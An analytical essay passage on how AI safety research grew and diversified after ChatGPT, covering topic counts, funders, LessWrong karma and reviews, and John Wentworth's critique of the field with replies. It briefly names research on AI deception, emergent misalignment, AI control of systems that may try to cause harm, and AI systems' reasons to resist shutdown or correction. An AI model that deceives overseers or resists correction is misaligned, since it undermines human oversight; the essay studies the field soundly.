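| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended, for example with human feedback | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 13% |
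| Red-teaming | Attack models on purpose to find their faults | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other defences around a model in use | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other topics | – | 267 | 11% |

Several of the 17 topics have hardly any papers, so counting topics exaggerates the variety. A better measure is 1 divided by the chance that two papers picked at random are on the same topic. That chance, which is the sum of the squares of each topic's share of the papers, is 16.4 percent. The measure is therefore 6.1, so the papers are about as varied as they would be if they were spread evenly over six topics. It would be 17 if all the topics were the same size, and 1 if every paper were on the same topic.

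This figure combines eight years of papers, three-quarters of them from 2025 and 2026. Only 114 date from before 2023, so whatever their topics, the combined score for papers from 2023 onwards must be between about 5.5 and 6.5.

The pooled totals are consistent with very different scores for the early papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it in 2023. If half of the early papers were about adversarial robustness and the rest were spread evenly over five other topics, their score would be 3.3, and variety would have risen a lot since then. If only a quarter were about adversarial robustness, with the rest spread the same way, the score would be 5.7, and variety would have hardly changed.

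The study's public data files list each paper's topic, so anyone can calculate the score for each year. Comparing those scores directly would be misleading, though, because small samples look less varied. Two random picks from the nine papers for 2019 will quite often be the same paper, which counts as a match. Even if the field's mix of topics had never changed, its score would have risen from about 4 in 2019 to 5.5 in 2022 and 6.1 in 2026. A fair comparison has to use only pairs of different papers, and even then nine papers are too few to say much about 2019.

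Research came to cover more topics. The earlier nine papers could cover at most nine of the 17 topics, but by 2026 every topic had at least two papers. Research on dangerous capabilities, deception and the monitoring of models in use started from almost nothing. Newcomers and established researchers together added new kinds of work, but the totals don't show whether effort became more evenly spread across topics.

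### What the 17 topics hide

The score also depends on how finely the categories divide the field. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes another database that a language model sorted into fixed categories. One reader objected that the "adversarial robustness" category was too broad, because attacks that use a model's internal workings are quite different from attacks by someone who can only type to it.

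Interpretability is an even better example. A December 2025 review of technical AI safety by Arb Research, a research consultancy, divides interpretability into 14 agendas and lists 202 pieces of work under them. The agendas include breaking a model's activity into recognisable concepts, tracing behaviour back to particular training examples, and comparing a model before and after further training. By the same measure as before, the 202 pieces are as varied as if they were spread evenly across nine agendas.

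If the conference papers on interpretability are split in roughly the same way, the score for the whole set rises from 6.1 to almost 11, without any change in the research. A yearly trend based on the 17 topics would miss any diversification within interpretability, the largest topic. The score would also stay the same if all interpretability researchers adopted one method.

Fixed categories fit new ideas especially poorly. The *Emergent Misalignment* paper of early 2025, whose lead author was probably a newcomer, led to a separate agenda in Arb Research's review, with 17 pieces of work by the end of November 2025. None of the 17 conference topics matches this agenda, so the papers that followed have to be classified under older ones.

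Where a study draws the boundary of alignment research also matters. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two largely parallel lines of alignment research, one about deceptive or very capable systems and the other about present harms such as social bias. The conference study puts the second line in a separate class. A newcomer's paper connecting the two would have been an unusual contribution, but the classifier would have had to assign it to a single class.

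### Who wrote the papers

In a second analysis, the researchers searched the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had an author affiliated with a listed group or acknowledged one. In 2026, this was true of 150 (16 percent) of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve.

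Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the share of papers linked to an organisation on the list also fell in the later figures. About a third of the papers from before 2026 had a link, roughly twice the share in 2026. Organisations on the list supported many more papers each year, but everyone else's output grew even faster. The yearly total of papers with retrievable text rose by 945 between 2019 and 2026, and 800 of the additional papers had no link.

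The researchers estimate that they missed about a tenth of the links, partly because some acknowledgements appear deep in an appendix. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent. A larger risk is that the list is out of date. Any new group the researchers didn't know about would count as outside the safety community, and there are many new groups.

An author's links don't always show whether they belong to the community around the forums. A doctoral student who reads LessWrong every day but has an ordinary university grant would count as unlinked, while a Google DeepMind engineer who has never heard of LessWrong would count as linked. But *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, also suggests that much of the work came from outside that community. It used a broader definition of safety research and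 found that the most articles came from Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, none of which grew out of the forums.

The ranking of individual organisations depends on what counts as leading a paper:

| Organisation | Papers it led | Papers with any affiliated author |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | – |
| Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | 46 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | – | 74 |
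| Anthropic | – | 51 |

A company was counted as leading a paper only if its own researchers led the work, but a fellowship could be counted if it was mentioned in the acknowledgements. The rule was also looser for universities and institutes, so Mila probably ranks too high. The second column better shows how much the laboratories were involved. In 65 of the 107 papers with a DeepMind author, somebody else led the work. This fits how MATS operates, with company researchers mentoring people from outside.

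Funding was much more concentrated than authorship. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder, appears in 10. If most independent work on safety depends on one funder, its preferences could limit the range of topics even as the number of authors grows. Most of the unlinked papers presumably relied on university or company money, so growth outside the safety community may have made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

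### Were these authors newcomers?

Many of the people who published safety papers at these conferences in 2026 were probably newcomers. The conferences accepted only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022. Even if each paper had six authors and nobody appeared twice, that makes fewer than 700 people. The 999 safety papers in 2026 very likely had several thousand authors, so most of those authors can't have published on safety at these conferences before ChatGPT, though a few will have published on it elsewhere.

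The newcomers who changed the published literature could be almost entirely different people from those who filled LessWrong's moderation queue. A professor who has studied machine learning for twenty years and writes a first safety paper in 2024 is new to alignment, but already has students, computers and experience of peer review, and may never have thought of posting on a forum.

Public data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could use the dates of each author's first safety paper and first machine-learning paper to compare three groups: people who worked on safety before November 2022, experienced researchers who moved into it later, and people new to research altogether. If the newcomers work on a wider range of topics than the first group, they diversified the field. If they mostly work on alignment training and interpretability, they made it larger but not much more varied.

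Growth in one method gives some reason to expect crowding. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 arXiv papers on training with human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, though many of the researchers probably just wanted better chatbots. It also sorts 323 events in the field's history, from 2005 to June 2026, into 18 directions. Foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of the events early on to 6 percent recently, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent. One person chose the events, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large shift.

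### Research before ChatGPT

*Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half of the researchers who answered a 2022 survey called the Alignment Forum their main outlet. Counting only conference papers would therefore have missed much of the alignment field just before ChatGPT brought in newcomers.

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022) gives the best picture of alignment research before ChatGPT. The project began at AI Safety Camp and analysed 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. Output had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400, so the field was already expanding quickly when the results were published in June 2022.

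They didn't start with a list of topics. A language model turned each title and abstract into 768 numbers, chosen so that similar articles get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorted the articles into five groups by how close together these numbers were. The researchers read a selection from each group and gave it a name:

- **Agent alignment:** aligning systems that act in an environment and usually learn from rewards.
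- **Alignment foundations:** clarifying the basic concepts, often with mathematics.
- **Tool alignment:** aligning systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- **AI governance:** the political, economic and ethical side of advanced AI.
- **Value alignment:** finding out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it.

In 2022, work on foundations appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, while applied work appeared mostly on arXiv. The forum summary *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* describes the foundations group as insular and poorly connected to applied research. The group's work included most of the field's seminal work, but a few prolific people wrote much of it.

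In the conference study, only 27 of the 2,328 papers, about 1 percent, are on agent foundations, the topic closest to theory. Theorists already published mostly on the forum, so this small share doesn't show that theory collapsed. Comparing the 2022 groups with the 2026 conference topics would make the field seem to have become far more applied, even if every theorist had kept working.

Kirchner and colleagues' first chart showed arXiv papers on alignment declining after 2020. They suspected a problem and found that the reading lists they had used to collect papers mostly dated from 2020 or earlier. They then trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's main AI category. After they added the missing papers, the chart showed a rapid rise instead. The new papers also filled some of the gap between research on foundations and research on agent alignment, which suggests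 that part of that gap came from how they had collected the data.

Repeating their method on forum and arXiv writing from 2026 could show whether the articles form more groups or cover a wider range. This would avoid fixed topics, but an algorithm may separate forum posts from papers because of their style, and it gives most weight to questions that are easy to write about. Arb Research tried automatic grouping for its 2025 review and didn't find the results very good.

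### The yearly shallow reviews

Arb Research's review was the third in a series that covers forum posts as well as papers. The reviews are called "shallow" because the compilers aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spend only an hour or two on each entry. The series groups work by research agenda and excludes policy.

The 2023 review had about 200 links, the 2024 review about 300 and the 2025 review about 800. Arb Research explains the increase by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." It estimates that the field grew around 20 percent a year. At that rate, 200 links would have become 288 after two years, so most of the increase came from looking harder.

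The way reviewers searched for AI safety research changed between 2024 and 2025. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the compilers collected every Alignment Forum post and went through the top 100 by karma and novelty. They also searched arXiv and conferences for people who don't post on the forums, who they said had become hard to find because parts of AI safety were now mainstream. In 2025 Arb Research started with more than 3,000 links, including LessWrong's AI posts and the papers of about 120 safety researchers. A language model sorted the links first, and people then checked the results by hand. Arb Research also asked 50 safety researchers to review the parts they knew best.

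These reviews are more useful for finding work that the conferences miss. For example, the conference study found 9 papers in eight years on control, which looks for ways to use an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Arb Research listed 22 pieces of work on control in one year. Likewise, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the review's website, lists 53 papers from one year that test models' general capabilities, autonomy or knowledge of dangerous weapons, while the conferences accepted 55 papers on dangerous capabilities in eight years. The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it.

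The reviews also show that what people work on has changed a lot. One compiler of the 2023 review wrote that the active research agendas had "changed completely" over the previous five years. He was glad to see new types of contributor, including a group of philosophers and others applying a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Many of these changes happened before ChatGPT or just after it, so the newcomers joined a field whose ideas were already changing quickly.

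A measure of diversity should count the agendas that disappear as well as the new ones. The 2024 review listed the agent foundations programme at Yudkowsky's institute as inactive because the institute had turned to policy, though some of its researchers continued elsewhere. An agenda with no public output for a year isn't necessarily abandoned. The review found none in 2024 from Anthropic's work on supervising a model by reading its written reasoning, but the closely related agenda of monitoring written reasoning had 17 entries in 2025.

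The compilers sometimes overlook an agenda. Steve Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. The 2023 review included his agenda, but the 2024 review left it out until he pointed out the omission in the comments. A reader who compared the two original lists would have wrongly concluded that the field had lost one of its more unusual approaches.

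*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, covers about 70 research agendas, which are unevenly spread over the problems they might solve. It lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 that address AI systems' reasons to resist shutdown or correction. The categories come from one researcher's list of core problems, and an agenda can count towards more than one problem. Even so, a field can add many agendas while leaving some problems to a few people.

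### How much a count of papers can tell

The measured size and growth of safety research depend heavily on how it is defined. ETO's *AI safety* attributes 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 to authors in the United States, or 21 percent of the world total. That implies a total of about 56,000 articles, which is more than the conference study covered on all subjects combined. The conference study found 585 safety papers over the same years. By ETO's definition, American output grew by 66 percent in that time and Chinese output by 365 percent, while the conference study found a 41-fold increase. Both counts show growth, but the 41-fold increase applies only to a narrow kind of paper at three conferences.

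A high count also doesn't mean that the papers are useful. The conference study discusses scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but reports that language models were poor at this and that human judges could contradict each other. The seven-point score measures how central safety is to a paper, so a careless paper entirely about safety would score higher than an excellent one that touches on it.

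That score could still help show whether the field has been diluted with work only loosely connected to safety. If newer papers score lower on average, it probably has. If the scores have held up, the extra papers are at least about safety, though they could still be weak. The conferences' acceptance rates don't settle whether quality changed, because they stayed roughly steady, which could happen whether the average submission got better or worse.

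The 2024 shallow review responds to the objection that a very long list fools people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. It disagrees that this is a reason not to make one, but warns that "activity is not the same as progress". Arb Research added a year later that the review mostly captures work on problems that people already know how to write papers about. Every count in this section has the same limit, and would miss a newcomer with a strange and valuable idea who hasn't yet found a way to turn it into an experiment.

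The conference study suggests checking whether papers linked to safety organisations cite independent ones, which could show whether the new work reaches people who might use it. Kirchner and colleagues found that two parts of a much smaller field were working largely separately in 2022. If the 800 additional independent papers and the 145 additional linked ones rarely cite each other, the field has gained variety that most of its researchers do not see.

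## How experienced researchers judge the change

LessWrong readers vote on a post when it appears, and about a year later they can vote again in an annual review of the site's best writing. Some experienced researchers have also published judgments of the whole field. The harshest is by John Wentworth, who had complained in 2022 about newcomers' first ideas.

### Karma

GreaterWrong, another website for reading LessWrong's posts, ranks each year's posts by karma. The 50th post has 261 points in the list for 2022, 267 in the list for 2024 and 304 in the list for 2025. Scores near the top were nearly the same in 2022 and 2024, then rose by 14 percent in 2025, the year of record traffic.

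A post can earn more karma simply because more people see it. If 2 percent of readers upvote a post and the average vote is worth 3 points, it will earn 120 points from 2,000 readers and 180 from 3,000. Users' votes also count for more as they gain karma.

*Sort forum posts by* proposes correcting for this on the EA Forum by adjusting each post's score for how active the site was that month. At the time of the proposal, 32 of the Forum's 50 highest-scoring posts were less than a year old. This correction is hard to make for LessWrong because Lightcone's two sets of traffic figures for 2024 disagree. The flat scores could mean that the best posts stayed about as good, or that a change in the number of voters hid a change in quality.

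Karma also measures interest more than it measures research. The top three posts of 2024 were Lightcone's fundraising appeal, an album and a collection of OpenAI emails from a lawsuit. The top post of 2025 was a short story. *Forum karma overrates some posts* similarly argues that easy subjects attract many votes on the EA Forum because everyone has an opinion on them. One commenter feared that people would use this argument to shut down discussions that newer users cared about.

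### The annual reviews

LessWrong holds its review in December and January, when the hype around a post has faded and its flaws have had time to show. Members nominate posts, review them and then vote. The figures below come from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (which also covers 2021), *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

| Year of the posts | Posts published | Posts nominated | Share nominated | Voters |
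|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,506 | 452 | 10% | 238 |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 11% | 333 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 11% | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 14% | 363 |

The share of LessWrong posts that members nominated held steady in 2023, though it should have fallen if newcomers had filled the site with weak posts. In 2024 the site published 1,438 fewer posts than the year before and members nominated nine more, so the missing posts were probably not ones people would have valued. This is fairly good evidence that weak posts didn't dilute what visitors read. It isn't evidence about submissions, because moderators had been rejecting far more of them since spring 2023. Members could also have become more generous with their nominations.

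Most voters were not newcomers. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* limited voting to accounts created before 1 January 2023, which excluded anyone who joined more than a month after ChatGPT's release, although they could still write reviews. Established users' votes also counted for more. In the 2022 review, 121 of the 333 voters had at least 1,000 karma. They cast 56 percent of the votes, and LessWrong gave their votes triple weight. If all votes had been the same size before this weighting, the group would have had 79 percent of the total voting weight.

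Starting with the next review, the site multiplied each vote by the user's strong-vote power, which is around 8 or 9 for most long-term members and as high as 14 for a few. The organisers thought the old rule gave too little weight to people who had shown good judgment for years. The change is reasonable if the aim is to learn what experienced members value, but it also means that a newcomer whose good idea they dislike will do badly on both measures.

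The reviews at least rank posts differently from karma. Only about 20 of the 50 posts with the most karma in 2024 made the review's top 50. On the EA Forum, *Improving Karma* found a correlation of 0.47 between a ranking by inflation-adjusted karma and a later vote on the best posts of the decade. More than half of the posts in that vote weren't among the 371 with the most karma.

Detailed reviews are scarcer than votes. About 100 people wrote reviews in each of the last two rounds. The organisers extended the discussion period in *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review*, partly to get more critical reviews of the posts that were about to win.

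### How many of the best posts came from newcomers

The rankings don't record when authors joined, so identifying newcomers depends on recognising their names. The ten highest-ranked posts about AI in the *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* were by Buck Shlegeris, Dan Hendrycks, Yudkowsky, Habryka, Tom Davidson, Lawrence Chan, Zack Davis, Hubinger, Wentworth and Alex Turner, all of whom were active before ChatGPT came out. The eleventh is about strange strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made GPT models misbehave. Its lead author, Jessica Rumbelow, is a borderline case because she was at MATS that winter. Nina Panickssery, who was probably a newcomer, came 168th with a post on steering models.

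LessWrong's page of winners for 2024 includes about 20 posts on AI risk or alignment, and newcomers may have written or co-written three of them. One presents gradient routing, the training method that MATS participants helped to develop. In another, Adam Shai, a former neuroscientist, used a theory called computational mechanics to predict a pattern inside a language model, and then found it. In the third, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, used singular learning theory to correct a common assumption about which solutions neural networks prefer.

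If all three count, newcomers had a part in about 15 percent of the leading AI posts. That share is not strikingly low, since fewer than a quarter of respondents to the 2024 census had found the community after ChatGPT's release. It is also very rough, because a different join date for a single author would change it by 5 percentage points. Joe Carlsmith alone wrote six of that year's winning posts.

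The newcomers may do better in later reviews. *Emergent Misalignment* had the 38th-highest karma of 2025, and members have not finished voting on that year's posts.

### Wentworth's case against the field

On 26 December 2024, Wentworth posted *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay he called a postmortem. He had hoped researchers would settle on good ways to attack the central problems, but he now thought that hope was basically dead. He wrote that most of them were like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see. He didn't try to prove this, saying a full argument would run to hundreds of pages. Instead, he linked to earlier essays and explained how he thought the field had got there.

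His main explanation is that researchers tend to stay with work that produces visible results, whether or not those results matter, and that this can happen without anyone being foolish. In his example, Alice and Bob enter the field through a programme such as MATS. Alice spends several months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AIs argue in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him because they can see that he has results but can't easily measure whether they will matter.

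A difference in how often people give up is enough to change what a field works on. In a hypothetical group of 100 newcomers, half work on hard problems and half on easy ones. If 30 percent of those on hard problems and 5 percent of those on easy ones drop out every six months, about 12 and 41 will be left after two years. The share working on hard problems falls from 50 to 23 percent, though no one has switched to an easier problem.

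This would reduce variety even if newcomers arrived with very different interests. But Wentworth acknowledges that this kind of selection favours easy work whether or not that work is right. The model explains how a field could go wrong, but does not show that alignment research did.

He thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. The head of a company who wants to win the race to build powerful AI also needs a safety strategy. If one respected thinker says that alignment is incompatible with racing and another's views leave some room for racing, the company will adopt the more convenient view and probably simplify it in its own favour.

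Wentworth also thinks newcomers flinch away from hard problems. In his example, Carol notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors her method relies on. She wonders whether she could do without them, sees no way to begin, and within seconds goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for instance by saying that her work is only meant for near-term AIs, which will solve the harder problem themselves.

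He supports this with a workshop in which Raemon had people plan their way through levels of a puzzle game before making a move. Participants repeatedly said that a level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They gave the assumption about a 70 percent chance, and they were wrong every time. The workshop shows that people make convenient assumptions when they are stuck, but not that newcomers do so more than veterans. Raemon had described a similar pattern on LessWrong in 2023, in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, where he wrote that many people turned to governance and community building because original research seemed harder.

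Finally, Wentworth blamed recruitment. He believed that most of the newcomers had come through effective altruism clubs at universities and were fairly ordinary science and engineering students. He thought that any progress on the central problems required roughly the ability and knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate, and that a machine learning doctorate wasn't equivalent. His own highest degree is a bachelor's, so he meant the level of skill rather than the credential. He wanted the field to recruit physicists and let them form a mostly separate community.

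### The replies

Reviewers disagreed about the essay, which made the top 50 for 2024. One gave it −4, and another called speculation about opponents' mental failings their least favourite kind of LessWrong post. A third gave it +4 and praised its account of selection and flinching, but thought people could do great work by following their curiosity, without always asking whether their work solved the whole problem.

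The reviewer who voted −4 said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS participants. MATS's admissions data partly support the reviewer, since a fair number of applicants had doctoral-level education. But the data don't separate physics from machine learning, so they don't refute most of Wentworth's claim about skill. The reviewer's more important objection was that much of what Wentworth called looking under the streetlight was sensible. If two problems matter equally and researchers can make progress on only one, they should work on that one.

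Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* that most work in any field is poor but progress happens anyway. He compared critics of empirical alignment work to language researchers who used to say that neural networks were learning only the surface of language. The networks kept improving while those researchers waited for someone to tackle the true essence of language.

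Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao answered that this had been true of AI in general. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how models improve with size, though it turned out to be one of the most important of its time. It was unclear then whether a program that wrote amusing articles about unicorns was a step towards general intelligence.

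Wentworth proposed judging whether work is useful by asking if it will still apply after researchers solve the rest of the problem, when AI systems may look quite different. Gao thought interpretability might pass this test, and Wentworth largely agreed. He said that with about ten times as much time as the field seemed to have, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. This is a large concession, because interpretability is the biggest topic in the conference papers and attracts many newcomers. Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon very powerful AI will arrive.

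Another commenter objected to the story of Alice and Bob. Some approaches can be proven not to work, but nobody has proven this about debate or eliciting latent knowledge. The commenter suspected that people often say trial and error can't solve a problem when they have only stopped at the first obstacle. On this view, Alice may have been wrong to leave, and perhaps should have done what Bob is doing.

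Theoretical work has difficulties too, because a researcher can spend years on elegant mathematics without finding out whether it applies to real machines. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an EA Forum essay, agrees with Wentworth that the field wasn't on track but draws almost the opposite lesson. It points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks, and predicts the same for alignment.

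Some people in the community Wentworth favoured also disagreed with him. He had praised ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a gathering of people who weren't flinching. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise it, responded with a parody in which a physicist named John chooses "provocative dismissal" over the effort of understanding other people's research.

### Whether newcomers caused it

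Even if Wentworth is right about the state of the field, newcomers may not have caused it. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how alignment researchers spent the past decade helping to make AI more capable. He argues that an approach he calls "pragmatic alignment" let the three leading companies push ahead in the name of safety, and that the distinction between safety research and ordinary AI research lost most of its meaning. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* says his main criticism is that alignment researchers failed to see that science advances through new concepts.

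Most of the people in Ngo's history were established well before ChatGPT. If he is right, newcomers joined a field whose leaders had already chosen practical work on current systems, and programmes then matched the newcomers with those leaders.

A researcher whom Yudkowsky's institute had once funded replied to Wentworth with another explanation. The institute had pioneered the theoretical approach, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that the approach was hopeless. On this account, newcomers who avoided theory after 2022 were taking the advice of the field's best-known theorists. The researcher also thought the institute had been something of an echo chamber and hadn't paid enough attention to earlier research.

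The earlier researchers' record is also open to question. Wei Dai, who has written on LessWrong since its early years, replied to Ngo that the institute had once planned to build a safe superintelligence with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. An early contributor to the mathematics of agent foundations wrote that he loved the subject but didn't think it had much to do with aligning the AIs companies are building now. Experienced researchers disagree about what the central problems are, so they can't easily say how far newcomers have strayed from them.

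### What happened in 2025 and 2026

*Emergent Misalignment* is a hard case for Wentworth's argument. The experiment was about as tractable as alignment research gets, but it studied how behaviour carries over from training to new situations, which is close to the centre of the alignment problem on almost any account. Wentworth could correctly answer that the paper found a difficulty and didn't remove it.

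Anthropic's automated researchers fit his description better, because they worked on faults that people had already defined and could score. A system that searches for higher scores will work on whatever is easiest to measure, and much faster than Bob. Whether this matters depends on how much of the remaining problem people can turn into a score.

Researchers inside the companies still discuss the harder part of alignment. In May 2025 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI", and in November Hubinger published "Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem". LessWrong's readers clearly didn't reward only the comfortable view. Both posts were among the 50 with the most karma that year, as were Wentworth's attack on AI control research and a post by Wei Dai. Dai argued that safety researchers should prefer problems that company leaders are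 likely to overlook, because leaders will delay a product until someone fixes the obvious ones.

A different approach may also get funding. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) described a new organisation called Sequent, which considers most leading companies' approach to alignment "essentially reactive". It wants principled reasons to believe that an AI which behaves well in training will also behave well in large, long tasks that nobody can control. Sequent plans to pursue several distinct approaches, and hopes to raise $100–150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years. That many staff would equal 7 to 13 percent of McAleese's count of technical researchers in 2025. Sequent was still looking for funders, but if its plans succeed, they will weaken the claim that funders only support easy work.

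Others have concluded that the easy work may be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research and expected current methods to work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent even if alignment makes no further progress. The article argues, however, that some of the biggest problems are still far from solved.

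The writer of a reply to *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* takes a position between these views. The writer considers the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work some of the most promising on the deep difficulties, but thinks it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that the incremental work most people do doesn't help, since better measurements and better scientific understanding may be most of what the field needs.

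### The case for a larger field

Growth can lower the average quality of a field's research and still add excellent projects. In his reply to Gao, Wentworth points to the main risk, which is that weak projects will become fashionable and get the funding. Some of the excellent projects might then never happen.

Nate Soares, who was running Yudkowsky's institute in 2022, gave a reason to expect the right newcomers to bring a variety of ideas. He had tried several times to get capable researchers to work together in one direction, and had failed. He found that people with a useful intuition about alignment were rare, and that each new one tended to pursue a new direction. He was describing a small number of unusual people, so his experience doesn't contradict Wentworth's complaint that most beginners are alike.

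Wentworth himself makes one of the better arguments for outsiders. He said in the comments that he wanted physicists less for their intelligence than for the many mathematical tools they know. Researchers usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles one in another subject and borrowing a method from there. Shai and Murfet both did this in their posts, and members voted both posts into the top 50. Wentworth would also like many newcomers, so the disagreement is about which ones the field should recruit.

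Another commenter doubted that physicists had the crucial skills, and thought the work required creativity, careful judgment and a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade. This makes funding difficult, because slow progress looks much like no progress. Someone replied that conversation could speed things up. Neither Einstein nor Darwin was thinking entirely alone, since Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters in his life and Darwin at least 7,591.

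The field may also be bad at taking in the people Wentworth wants. A doctoral student in physics replied that they had followed LessWrong for years, thought AI would probably kill everyone, and would happily work as an underpaid assistant to somebody with big theoretical ambitions. The only route they could see was applying to MATS, which they feared would lead them to the kind of research Wentworth was criticising. Screwtape, who runs the community census, raised a related worry in one of the winning posts of 2024, that projects get harder for beginners to take over as they grow and become more complex, and can crowd out the smaller places where people used to learn.

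### What the testimony is worth

Some of these judgements rest on direct experience. Raemon was reading new users' posts every day when he described them in 2023, and the physics student knew which opportunities seemed available. Wentworth's essay is also partly first-hand, since he refers to the large majority of the people he talks to. But he recruits for his own way of working and spends a lot of time arguing with people who work differently, so his sample is far from random. He describes his claim about university clubs as only his understanding.

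Clear cases of established researchers leaving because of newcomers are hard to find. Garriga-Alonso left because he was optimistic about alignment. The user who stopped participating after LessWrong rate-limited them blamed the moderators. People who gradually post less rarely announce it, and a researcher who posted less in 2024 could have been busy, bored or working at a company that discourages public writing.

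A survey of people who published on alignment before November 2022 would be more useful than another essay. Respondents could report how much time they now spend on weak work, which newcomers' results they have used, and which problems they consider central. The last answer matters most, because researchers who agree on every fact about the newcomers could still disagree about whether the field has improved if they consider different problems central.
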